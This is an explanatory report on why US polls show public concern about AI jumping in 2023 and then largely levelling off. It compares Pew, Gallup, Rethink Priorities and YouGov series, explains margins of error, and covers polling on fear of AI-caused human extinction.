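# Why measured public concern about AI levelled off after 2023 while AI capabilities kept improving

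## What is the puzzle, and how is concern about AI measured?

AI risk concern is the worry, nervousness or expectation of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) that people report to pollsters. Pollsters track it by repeating the same question every year or so. In the United States, concern rose sharply in 2023, after the American AI company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In December 2022, 38% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By the following summer the figure was 52%, and Pew's three later readings, the last from June 2026, are all within two points of that.

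Over the same years, developers released programs that could generate realistic video from a sentence of text or hold a spoken conversation at normal speed, as well as chatbots far stronger than the first widely used one. The puzzle is why concern jumped around the time that first chatbot arrived and then, on several of the best-known measures, stopped rising as the technology improved.

The polling company Ipsos, which runs a yearly survey called the AI Monitor, summed up the puzzle in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries: "Opinions about AI are not changing as fast as the technology itself." Ipsos described one sudden shift in opinion, between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, and attributed it to ChatGPT.

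In September 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys US adults, reported that worry about AI had barely changed between its surveys of mid-2024 and early 2025. It suggested that worry may be tapering off as AI use and powerful language models become normal, but it wanted a third survey before calling this a plateau. A plateau here means a period in which answers to the same question change by no more than sampling error can explain. Rethink Priorities also expected that a highly visible advance, or a major event involving AI, could still change how worried people are.

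Ipsos described a pattern, while Rethink Priorities also offered an explanation for one. The explanation goes further than the data, since two similar readings could result from people growing used to AI, growing bored of it or having made up their minds in 2023. The levelling off is also puzzling only if worry should rise with capability, and someone who decided in 2023 that AI would become powerful and dangerous has no obvious reason to worry more when it does become powerful.

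### Releases and fieldwork

Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the launch of ChatGPT's new underlying model on March 14, 2023. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. In February 2024 the company previewed Sora, which turns a written description into a video of up to a minute, but according to OpenAI's *Creating video from text*, only safety testers and some artists, designers and film-makers could use it. On May 13, OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced a model that answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as people do in conversation. It only matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, so for many users the improvement was in how it felt to talk to.

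Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and let anyone download it. Google's Veo 3 added sound and speech to generated video that May. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Sora 2, a video model with its own social app, at the end of September.

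Developers choose which tests to include in their announcements, so an independent measure is useful. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimates were about five minutes for GPT-4 and about two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5, released about two and a half years later. That is more than a twentyfold increase over a period when Pew's figure for concern stayed roughly flat.

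A capability gain here means an improvement in what AI systems can do, whether or not the public notices, and there are reasons to think much of the public did not. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be subtle in casual conversation and appeared only when a task was complex enough. At launch, the company also limited GPT-4 in ChatGPT to paying subscribers and capped their usage. Someone who used only the free version could have gone through the spring of 2023 without using GPT-4.

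The table sets these releases beside the fieldwork of two US surveys, that is, the days on which the pollsters collected answers.

| Period | Releases | Pew Research Center fieldwork | Rethink Priorities fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | – | November 1–7 | – |
| Late 2022 | ChatGPT (November 30) | December 12–18 | – |
| March–August 2023 | GPT-4 (March 14) | July 31–August 6 | April; June |
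| February–May 2024 | Sora preview (February 15); GPT-4o (May 13) | – | – |
| July–September 2024 | o1-preview (September 12) | August 12–18 | July–September |
| January–June 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (January 20); Veo 3 (May 20) | June 9–15 | February–April |
| August–September 2025 | GPT-5 (August 7); Sora 2 (September 30) | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | – | June 22–28 | – |

Pew was already polling twelve days after ChatGPT came out, and its December 2022 reading of concern was only one point above the one from 2021. The jump in concern came over the next seven months, which included GPT-4's release and a great deal of argument about AI, so crediting the whole jump to ChatGPT's launch is a bit loose. The Rethink Priorities series has no reading from before the boom to compare with, because its first poll, on April 14, 2023, came a month after GPT-4.

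Yearly polls also miss changes in concern that fade between surveys. Sora's preview came in February 2024, six months before the next Pew survey. If the clips alarmed people but the alarm wore off by June, Pew's August figure would be the same as if nobody had cared. Pew could also have missed a brief reaction to GPT-5 and Sora 2, which had been out for most of a year when it next asked. Rethink Priorities suggested in September 2025 that worry was tapering, but it had finished collecting answers in April, before the release of Veo 3, GPT-5 and Sora 2.

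### What the questions ask

A trend question is one that a pollster repeats with the same wording and answer options so that the results can be compared over time. Such questions about AI are relatively scarce. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on the subject using a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, but still listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps.

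Even Pew's question has changed slightly. Since December 2022 Pew Research Center has asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, offering three answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In 2021 Pew opened the interview with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead. Pew prints all six results as one series. The change in wording probably had little effect, since the 2021 and 2022 results are close, and it cannot explain the jump in 2023, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys used identical wording.

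The design of the answers matters more, because Pew asks people to weigh their concern against their excitement. Someone in the middle group who becomes both more worried and more excited stays there. Someone who already chose "more concerned than excited" in 2023 has no stronger answer to choose, however much their worry has grown since.

Rethink Priorities asks how much people worry in their daily lives about AI's impact on themselves and on society, on a scale from "not at all" to "nearly all the time". A majority of Americans choose one of the two lowest answers. This is consistent with Pew's finding that about 50% are more concerned than excited about AI, because many people dislike the direction of AI but rarely think about it day to day.

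Expected harm is a judgement about consequences. Gallup (2026), for instance, measures it by asking whether AI does more harm than good. This judgement may not match how worried a person is. A retired accountant may expect AI to wreck the job market without worrying about it, while a nervous student may worry about AI but expect it to do good on the whole. Dreksler and colleagues say that what people think about a thing, how they feel about it and how they act on it are distinct, and that the vast majority of survey questions about AI measure only what people think.

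*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026. All five found more negative than positive views, but the sizes of the groups varied widely depending on the question. Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected more harm from AI and 34% expected more good. In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle answer and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Using the 34% for one year and the 9% for the next would therefore show a large fall in optimism that had not happened.

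Salience is how important an issue is to people relative to other issues. Pollsters usually measure it with an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country. Someone may say she is concerned about AI when a pollster brings it up, yet think of prices, immigration and health care first when asked to name a problem herself. Salience could therefore fall, or rise for years, while the share of people who say they are concerned stays the same. Rethink Priorities' question about worry in daily life falls somewhere in between, because it measures how much people worry as well as whether they worry at all.

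### Who answers

A probability sample is recruited at random from the population. Pew recruits its American Trends Panel, a standing group of respondents, by drawing home addresses at random and inviting people by post. It then surveys most members online and a few by telephone. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who signed up to take surveys, often for a reward. The pollster selects respondents from this pool and weights their answers, counting some more than others, so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education.

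Weighting does not fully correct the difference. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three panels of each type in 2021 by asking nearly 30,000 people the same questions and checking their answers against 28 official benchmarks, such as government survey data and the vote count. The random panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points. Much of this error appeared to come from people who made little effort to answer truthfully and tended to say "yes" to everything.

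A steady error in a poll doesn't affect the change it measures over time. If an opt-in panel overstates concern by six points every year, the six points drop out when one year is subtracted from another. But we can't be sure the error is steady, because the mix of volunteers changes as panel companies find new ways to recruit them. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison.

### When a difference between two polls is a change

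Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the population by luck. The margin of error is the range around a result within which sampling chance alone would usually place the true figure, and "usually" by convention means 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, it is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

With *p* at one half and *n* at 600, the margin of sampling error is 4 percentage points. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) stresses in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the calculation holds only for probability samples. Pollsters who use opt-in panels sometimes report a "credibility interval" in the same plus-or-minus style, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

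Now suppose that 40% of people call themselves worried in one year and 45% in the next, and that each poll has a margin of 4 points. The change is bigger than either margin, so it is tempting to call it real. But both polls carry their own luck, and the margin for the difference has to allow for both. As Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, explains, for independent samples the variances add, which means squaring the two margins, adding them and taking the root:

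√(4² + 4²) = 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points.

A rise from 40% to 45% falls short of that threshold, while a rise to 46% would clear it. The threshold is lower than the 8-point sum of the two margins because both polls are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions by chance. Franklin's example is President George W. Bush's approval rating, which dropped from 36% to 32% in a month between two polls of about 1,000 adults in early 2007. The margin for the difference was 4.15 points, so the drop was slightly too small to be statistically significant.

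Pew Research Center's surveys are more precise. Its June 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, and if an earlier survey was equally precise, a change between the two must reach about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. That threshold is probably a little too strict because Pew draws on a standing panel, and when some of the same people answer in both years, part of the sampling error is common to both samples and cancels out. Rounding, however, adds uncertainty. Two whole-number percentages can each be off by half a point, so an apparent one-point change may be almost zero or almost two points.

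A change within a small subgroup must be much larger than one in the full sample before chance is an unlikely explanation. AAPOR puts the margin of error for a subgroup of 200 people at 6.9 points, so by Franklin's rule the results for two such groups in successive years must differ by nearly 10 points.

A change smaller than the threshold does not prove that opinion stood still. If concern rose by two points a year, polls with 4-point margins would usually show no significant change from one year to the next, and someone who compared only neighbouring years could conclude each time that concern had levelled off. Over four years the rise would be eight points, well above the 5.7-point threshold. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* similarly advises that, in election polls, a series of small moves in one direction can be evidence of a real trend even if each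 is within the margin.

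## Did general concern about AI stop rising after 2023?

General concern stopped rising on some questions but not on others. The share of Americans who tell Pew Research Center that they are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023. On a Gallup question about whether AI does more harm than good, opinion became less negative in 2024, stayed there for a year and then became more negative again. YouGov (2025), which polls an opt-in panel of volunteers, found that workers were no more afraid for their own jobs in June 2025 than in July 2023, but that a growing share of people expected AI to be bad for society.

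The table lists the main American series. Gallup runs its survey with Bentley University, and Pulse is Rethink Priorities' survey of attitudes to charitable giving and various causes. Only Pew's series has results from before ChatGPT, so it is the only one that shows concern both before and after the jump in 2023.

| Series and question | Results | Sample | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel…" Share "more concerned than excited" | Nov 2021: 37%; Dec 2022: 38%; Aug 2023: 52%; Aug 2024: 51%; Jun 2025: 50%; Jun 2026: 52% | Probability panel; 3,488 adults in 2026 | Jump, then plateau |
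| Gallup, with Bentley University: "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…" Share answering that it does more harm than good | May 2023: 40%; Apr–May 2024: 31%; 2025: 31%; May 2026: 39% | Probability panel; 5,458 adults (2023), 5,835 (2024), 3,270 (2026) | Dip and return |
| Rethink Priorities, Pulse: how much people worry in daily life about AI's impact on them and on society. Share worrying at least "a fair amount" | Jul–Sep 2024: about 40%; Feb–Apr 2025: about 44%; less worry in Apr and Jun 2023 | Online, adjusted to match US adults; 2,444 (Apr 2023), 4,890 (2024), about 5,600 (2025) | Rise, then little change |
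| YouGov: "Do you think that the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society will be...?" Share "very" or "somewhat" negative | Dec 2024: 34%; Mar 2025: 40%; Apr: 41%; Jun: 47%; Aug: 45%; Jan 2026: 49%; Mar–Apr 2026: 46% | Opt-in panel; about 1,100 adult citizens per poll since June 2025 | Rise to mid-2025, then level |
| YouGov: how concerned workers are about "AI resulting in your losing your job, or having your hours or salary cut" | Jul 2023: 35%; Mar 2024: 35%; Aug 2024: 34%; Jun 2025: 35%; Mar–Apr 2026: 36% | Opt-in panel; employed respondents only | Flat throughout |

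### Concern weighed against excitement

Pew Research Center's figure for concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. If two Pew surveys are as precise as the latest one, a difference of more than about 2.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the earlier surveys were less precise, each would have needed a margin of error of about 10 points, roughly that of a random sample of 100 people, for chance to plausibly explain the rise.

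The four readings from August 2023 onwards are all within two points of each other, so every change since the jump could be due to chance. Because the readings are rounded, the two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 could be anything from just over one point to just under three, so there may have been a small real increase in the last year.

These surveys leave little room for a slow rise in concern that was too gradual to show up from one survey to the next. Measured concern was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023. Even with a generous allowance for sampling error and rounding, it could have risen by at most about three and a half points, or little more than a point a year. It had previously risen by 14 points in under eight months.

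The other two answers also levelled off. In 2023 the share of people who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who felt mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%. Since then the first has stayed between 36% and 38%, and the second between 9% and 11%. Excitement may still be falling, since the drop from 11% in 2024 to 9% in 2026 is slightly more than chance would usually produce, given that margins of error are narrower for small percentages. But the evidence is weak because this compares the highest and lowest of four readings.

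Pew's question can't detect growing worry among people who had already chosen its most negative answer in 2023. But that doesn't explain why this group stopped growing. Nearly half of adults gave some other answer in 2023 and could have switched to the most negative one later. Over the next three years, about as many people left the group as joined it.

Pew changed its method once while measured concern was flat. It ran the panel's surveys entirely online until June 2024 and has since interviewed some members by telephone. People sometimes answer a live interviewer differently from a web form, but Pew still does most of the survey online, so the change is very unlikely to have hidden a large rise in concern. Pew also varies the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" so that neither answer gains by always coming first.

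The same panel gave a quite different result on employment. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. The share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, and only 5% expected more jobs in either year. A seven-point rise is well outside chance. So between 2024 and 2026 more Americans came to expect one particular harm, and a serious one, while the balance of concern and excitement stayed put. (Among adults under 30 that balance did keep shifting towards concern.)

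### Harm weighed against good

Gallup's question asks for a verdict on AI, and on this question the public became noticeably less negative after 2023. In May of that year, 40% said AI does more harm than good. Gallup (2024) found 31% a year later. The margins of the two surveys were 1.8 and 2.1 points, so by Franklin's rule for differences the threshold is

√(1.8² + 2.1²) ≈ 2.8 points.

The fall was more than three times as large. Gallup got 31% again in 2025, so the 2024 result is hard to dismiss as the product of an unusual sample.

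The softening then reversed, with the share rising eight points in a year to 39% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Chance could explain that rise only if the 2025 and 2026 surveys each had a margin of error of nearly six points, and a random panel survey of 3,270 people should be much more precise.

Opinion has turned sharply against AI since 2025, but it barely changed over the three years from 2023, because 39% and 40% are practically the same. Comparing only the surveys at either end of that period would suggest a plateau and miss the nine-point fall and eight-point rise in between.

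In Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 56% of respondents thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 13% thought it did more good. By 2026 those shares had fallen to 52% and 9%. Because most people chose the middle answer, a modest change in mood can move many people into or out of the negative answer.

Far fewer people saw AI as harmful on balance in 2024 than in 2023, but some of Gallup's other measures barely changed. Bentley University and Gallup's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* presented the 2023 survey, and three in four still believed this in 2024. That year, 77% had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, about the same as in 2023. Trust improved in 2025, when 31% expressed at least some, but by then the share who saw AI as harmful had stopped falling. Many people seem to have revised their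 overall view of AI in 2024 without becoming more optimistic about jobs or companies.

By 2026 all three had worsened. The share expecting fewer jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79%, and trust in businesses fell from 31% to 27%. Gallup's jobs series was roughly flat for three surveys and then rose, which agrees with Pew's finding over a longer horizon.

Gallup and Pew both use random panels of American adults, so their main series probably disagree because they ask different questions. People can feel uneasy about AI without thinking it does net harm. In 2025, 50% told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 31% told Gallup that it does more harm than good. Even if everyone in the 31% was also in the 50%, another 19% of adults were uneasy but did not see net harm. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 13% for 2026.

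If some of these uneasy people decided during the year that AI did more harm than good, Gallup's figure would rise and Pew's would stay the same. The reverse could have happened in 2024. Gallup's figure would fall and Pew's would hold steady if some people stopped seeing net harm but were still more concerned than excited. This is only a guess, because different people answered the two surveys, but it means Pew's plateau and Gallup's dip can both be accurate.

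The 2023 surveys also differed in timing, with Gallup's fieldwork ending in mid-May and Pew's beginning on July 31. If hostility to AI peaked that spring and had partly faded by August, Gallup would have measured the peak, and Pew's flat stretch would have started just after it. Gallup has no 2022 reading to show whether 40% was unusually high.

### How much people worry

Rethink Priorities asks how much people worry about AI in their daily lives. In *Pulse 2024*, Jamie E and Moss (2024) reported that in summer 2024, 19% worried "not at all", 41% "only a little bit", 27% "a fair amount", 11% "a lot" and 3% "nearly all the time". In early 2025, "not at all" was still at 19%, while "only a little bit" had fallen to 37% and "a fair amount" had risen to 29%.

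To compare all five answers at once, Rethink Priorities uses a statistic called the probability of superiority. Imagine drawing one person at random from the later survey and one from the earlier survey. The statistic is the chance that the later person reports more worry, and the usual convention counts a tie as half:

P(later person more worried) + ½ × P(tie).

A value of .5 means neither group tends to be more worried, and a value of 1 would mean everyone in the later survey was more worried than everyone in the earlier one.

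In the published answers for 2024 and 2025, the person from 2025 worries more in about 37% of the possible pairs, the person from 2024 worries more in about 35%, and the remaining 28% or so are ties. Adding half the ties to the 37% gives 51%, which matches the .51 that Rethink Priorities reports, with an uncertainty range of .50 to .52.

The comparisons with 2023 gave larger values. Compared with April 2023, the probability of superiority was .58 for the 2024 survey and .59 for the 2025 survey. Compared with June 2023, it was .56 for 2024 and .57 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase had therefore happened by summer 2024.

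The values of .57 and .59 are best read as the size of a shift in worry across the whole population between 2023 and 2025. If worry followed a bell curve, .59 would mean that the curve had moved by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out people are. For .51, the movement would be about a thirtieth. Rethink Priorities instead explains .57 and .59 by saying that 57% to 59% of adults would be expected to report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. The statistic cannot give the share of individuals who became more worried, because it compares pairs of different people and includes half of the ties.

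Even so, the share who worried at least "a fair amount" rose from about 40% in 2024 to about 44% in 2025. With samples of around 5,000, that is more than simple sampling error would usually produce. Under a strict definition, even a rise this small probably rules out a plateau, although it is clearly smaller than the earlier rise.

The earlier rise is also uncertain because it compares two different kinds of poll. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about worry in a poll devoted to AI, which also covered a pause in AI research and the risk of extinction, whereas Pulse covers many other causes. The extinction questions might have made respondents more worried, in which case the true rise after 2023 was bigger than measured, but the change of setting could have had other effects too.

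The Pulse and Gallup results also moved in different directions. From the spring of 2023 to 2024, worry about AI rose in Pulse, while the belief that AI does net harm fell in Gallup. These can both be true of the same public. Someone who encounters AI every week has more occasions to worry about it than in 2023, even if she has also found it useful and no longer thinks it does more harm than good. Jamie E and Moss suggested that wider use of tools such as ChatGPT, along with media coverage of the risks, had made people's concerns more salient, but Moss said the surveys had not directly examined why worry was increasing.

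Rethink Priorities planned a third wave of Pulse for later in 2025 and wanted to see the results before calling this a plateau, but it does not appear to have published them. It had hoped to run Pulse every month, which would have let it track reactions to new models, but changes in its funding forced it to plan for quarterly surveys instead. For now, the series ends in April 2025 and has only two readings after 2023, which is weak evidence for a plateau.

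### Society's prospects and people's own jobs

YouGov's question about AI's effects on society showed the clearest rise while other measures were flat. The share expecting negative effects rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so a change of more than 5.7 points is unlikely to be sampling error alone. The 13-point rise is well above that, though the margin of error is only a rough guide for opt-in polls.

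YouGov's figure then stopped rising. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it at 45% in August 2025, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) at 49% in January 2026, and *AI* (2026) at 46% around the start of April 2026, all within two points of the June 2025 result. So this series, which is the clearest evidence against a plateau in early 2025, levelled off at a higher level from the middle of that year.

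The intensity of concern may have kept growing for a while. The share of respondents who expected "very negative" effects from AI rose from 20% in August 2025 to 27% in January 2026. It was 24% in the next poll, so some of the increase was probably noise.

The big rise also warrants caution, because much of it depends on the first reading. From March 2025, when the share was 40%, the rise over the following year was six points, barely above the threshold. The share expecting positive effects has also fluctuated, from 26% in June 2025 to 32% in August, back to 26% in January and up to 31% in the spring. These swings seem more likely to come from changes in which volunteers took the survey than from changes in public opinion.

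Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas the figure in Pew's random panel was 3%. Such an error would create a false trend only if it grew over time, and there is no sign that this happened between December 2024 and June 2025. Still, Pew found no increase in concern between August 2024 and June 2025, and Gallup's harm figure was the same in 2025 as in 2024. YouGov's trend would be more convincing if a random panel had been asked the same question over the same months.

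The trend also has to exclude some YouGov results on similar questions because the answer options were different. In early March 2026, a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* asked about AI's effects on society, but used "entirely" and "mostly" instead of "very" and "somewhat", and included a middle answer for equally positive and negative effects. The negative share was 47%, much the same as in the regular series, but the positive share was 16%, about half of what YouGov found with its usual answers a few weeks later. Including that poll would have made optimism appear to fall sharply and then recover within a month.

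Workers' fears for their own jobs have changed much less. In five polls over nearly three years, between 34% and 36% of employed respondents were very or somewhat concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut. Only about half of the sample has a job, so each figure is based on roughly 500 people, and a comparison of any two polls could easily miss a real five-point rise. But a steady increase is unlikely when all five results are this close together.

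Workers from the same panel were far less consistent about their industries. In August 2024, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry. The share fell to 31% by June 2025 and rose to 41% in the spring of 2026. Those swings are too large for sampling error alone, and during the first half of 2025 they ran in the opposite direction to the answers to YouGov's question about society. Apparently people can become gloomier about AI's effect on society while becoming more hopeful about their own industry.

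In the spring of 2026, 46% of people expected AI to have negative effects on society, but 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. The share expecting negative effects on their own lives had been 31% the previous August, so it had not risen in eight months.

### Which measures levelled off?

Pew's question is the strongest evidence for a plateau because it has the longest record and a random sample. YouGov's question on workers' own jobs has a weaker sample and never recorded a rise, so it is evidence of stable concern rather than of a rise that stopped. Pulse supports a levelling off only between mid-2024 and early 2025, and Gallup's harm question shows a dip that had almost exactly reversed by 2026.

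Neither description fits YouGov's question about society or the questions about national job losses on the Pew and Gallup panels, where pessimism was higher in 2026 than in any earlier reading. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of randomly generated telephone numbers, also found in March 2026 that more people than before thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and in education.

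The polls suggest that the balance of concern and excitement levelled off after 2023, as did workers' fear of losing their own jobs, but that expected harm in general did not. YouGov's results fit fairly well with the idea that Americans grew more worried about the country but not about themselves. Quinnipiac's don't, because its question about daily life is personal, and Pew's question about how AI makes people feel isn't clearly about either the country or the respondent.

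Pew's data show a plateau only up to June 28, 2026, when its latest survey finished. That September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that concerns were rising quickly. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. That poll used a random panel but offered no neutral answer, so its 57% cannot be compared with Gallup's 39% to measure a rise over the summer. Pew's next survey will be a better test of whether concern has risen.

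## Did fear of human extinction follow the same course?

Fear of human extinction fell after 2023 and then came back, while Pew's measure of general concern hardly moved. Most of the evidence comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked members of its opt-in panel how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned. The share had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024 and was back up to 45% by the spring of 2026.

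| Fieldwork | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 14–18, 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | – | – | 36% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
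| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

### Which changes are larger than chance?

The series starts with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which has more than ten times as many respondents as any later poll. YouGov's published margins of error are usually about 30% wider than the simple formula gives, because weighting makes a sample less precise. With the same allowance, the first poll still has a margin of only about 0.9 points. The margin for the poll that YouGov ran in November 2023 is about 2.9 points. Concern fell by three points between the two, and the threshold for a difference is

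√(0.9² + 2.9²) ≈ 3.0 points.

Based on that figure alone, it's about as likely as not that anything had changed. But the share of people who were not very or not at all concerned rose from 40% to 47% over the same months, a rise of more than twice the threshold. Fear had therefore probably declined somewhat by November 2023.

The fall is much clearer in later polls. YouGov (2024) found that 39% were concerned in March 2024, seven points below the first reading, when chance would usually produce a gap of no more than four. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported the lowest figure, 36%, from around the start of December 2024. YouGov (2025) found almost the same level, 37%, in a new sample three months later, which suggests that the low was not the result of one odd sample.

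Concern then rose to 43% in June 2025. The six-point rise from March barely exceeds the 5.7-point threshold for two polls of this size, and the true rise could be below it because each total is the sum of two rounded percentages. The next poll removed most of the doubt, as YouGov (2026) found 45%, eight points above March 2025. The average rose from 36.5% in the two lowest polls to 44% in the two after them, and this 7.5-point rise is well above the threshold of about 4 points for the combined samples. These thresholds are only a rough guide because the respondents are volunteers, but both the fall and the recovery comfortably exceed them.

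The pattern is visible only over longer periods. If the two April 2023 polls are counted as one, there are six changes between successive polls. Four are small enough to be due to chance, and the other two are borderline.

### Changes in the sample and the questionnaire

YouGov interviewed all adults in its first poll and in November 2023, but only adult citizens in its second April 2023 poll and in every poll since 2024. This difference matters little because fewer than one US adult in ten is a non-citizen. Even if non-citizens were 20 points more concerned than citizens, leaving them out would lower the total by less than two points. Concern was also the same, at 46%, in the first poll of adults and the second poll, of citizens. The drop from that second poll to 36% is still well beyond what chance would explain.

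YouGov designed the second April poll partly in response to criticism of the first. The first poll asked about extinction after asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development. The pause question quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics could reasonably suspect that the earlier questions had frightened people into saying they were concerned. In the second poll, YouGov dropped the intelligence question and asked about extinction before the pause. It also listed eight other threats to humanity and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. YouGov did not ask the ten per cent who chose that answer how concerned they were.

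The total stayed at 46%, which suggests that the earlier questions had not inflated it much. But YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. For example, listing other ways humanity could end might make people more anxious, while the option to answer "impossible" would reduce the number who say they are concerned.

The questionnaire kept changing in later years. In March 2025, YouGov had people rate fifteen possible harms from AI shortly before it asked about extinction, and concern was still among the lowest in the series. In 2026, each person rated ten harms, and just before the extinction question YouGov asked whether to trust military leaders or AI with decisions about deadly force. That might have raised the latest figure a little.

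A bigger gap is that the series has no reading from before April 2023. YouGov first asked its question shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for the pause, when warnings about AI were widespread in the news. The 46% could have been a short-lived peak, a level that had held for years or the end of a steep climb. Pew recorded a jump on its question in 2023, but YouGov started asking too late to show whether fear of extinction jumped as well.

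### What does "how concerned" measure?

The wording is ambiguous, which no sample can fix. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) pointed out that some people may be rating how probable extinction is, others how bad it would be, and others how anxious they feel. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million may answer "very concerned" because they can't think of anything worse, while someone who thinks extinction quite likely but centuries away may answer "not very concerned".

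In the second April poll, YouGov asked people how likely they thought each of nine possible causes of extinction was, and how concerned they were about it. The results are some evidence that people can think a cause likely without being concerned about it. 62% considered an act of God at least somewhat likely, but only 42% were concerned about it, presumably because some believers don't regard that ending as a bad one. For AI the two figures were close, with 44% calling extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned.

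Naming a cause also seems to raise the share of people who say they are concerned. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning any causes, and 43% were concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end the human race also fears the end of the human race. YouGov attributed the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific scenario more likely than a general one that includes it. A quarter of respondents said they were concerned about extinction by alien invasion. The 46% figure for AI therefore doesn't show that 46% of Americans are seriously worried about it.

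This is less of a problem for interpreting the trend in concern than its level. Human extinction would have been as bad in 2024 as in 2023, so if people understood the question in the same way each time, they must have changed their minds about the probability or become less anxious, though it's hard to tell which.

In the same YouGov polls, the share of respondents who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or was at least somewhat likely to become so, fell from 60% in March 2025 to 54% in April 2026. That drop is slightly larger than chance would explain, and it happened while concern about extinction rose by eight points. If people had become more afraid because they noticed AI becoming more capable, we would expect the share who thought it could surpass human intelligence to rise too.

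Concern about extinction moved more closely with people's general opinion of AI. In March 2024, 42% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to have negative effects on society. That share also reached its low in December 2024, eight points down, and then recovered. The March 2024 reading shows that much of the steep rise in early 2025 was a return to an earlier level. Perhaps some people use the extinction question to express how much they dislike AI. But the two results aren't independent, because the same people answered both questions in each poll, and an unusually cheerful sample would lower both.

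### How likely do people think extinction is?

Elsey and Moss avoided the ambiguity by asking how likely extinction was within a set period. In April 2023, only 9% of their respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

These results look very different from the 44% who had told YouGov a few days earlier that extinction by AI was at least somewhat likely. But YouGov set no time limit, so its figure could include people thinking of the distant future. Elsey and Moss also used a different cut-off, which excluded people who answered "slightly likely".

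People may also be reluctant to admit a belief that makes them sound unhinged. To test for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to guess how many other Americans considered extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, while 9% had given that answer themselves. A few people may have hidden their own fears, but it's just as possible that people overestimate how alarmed others are.

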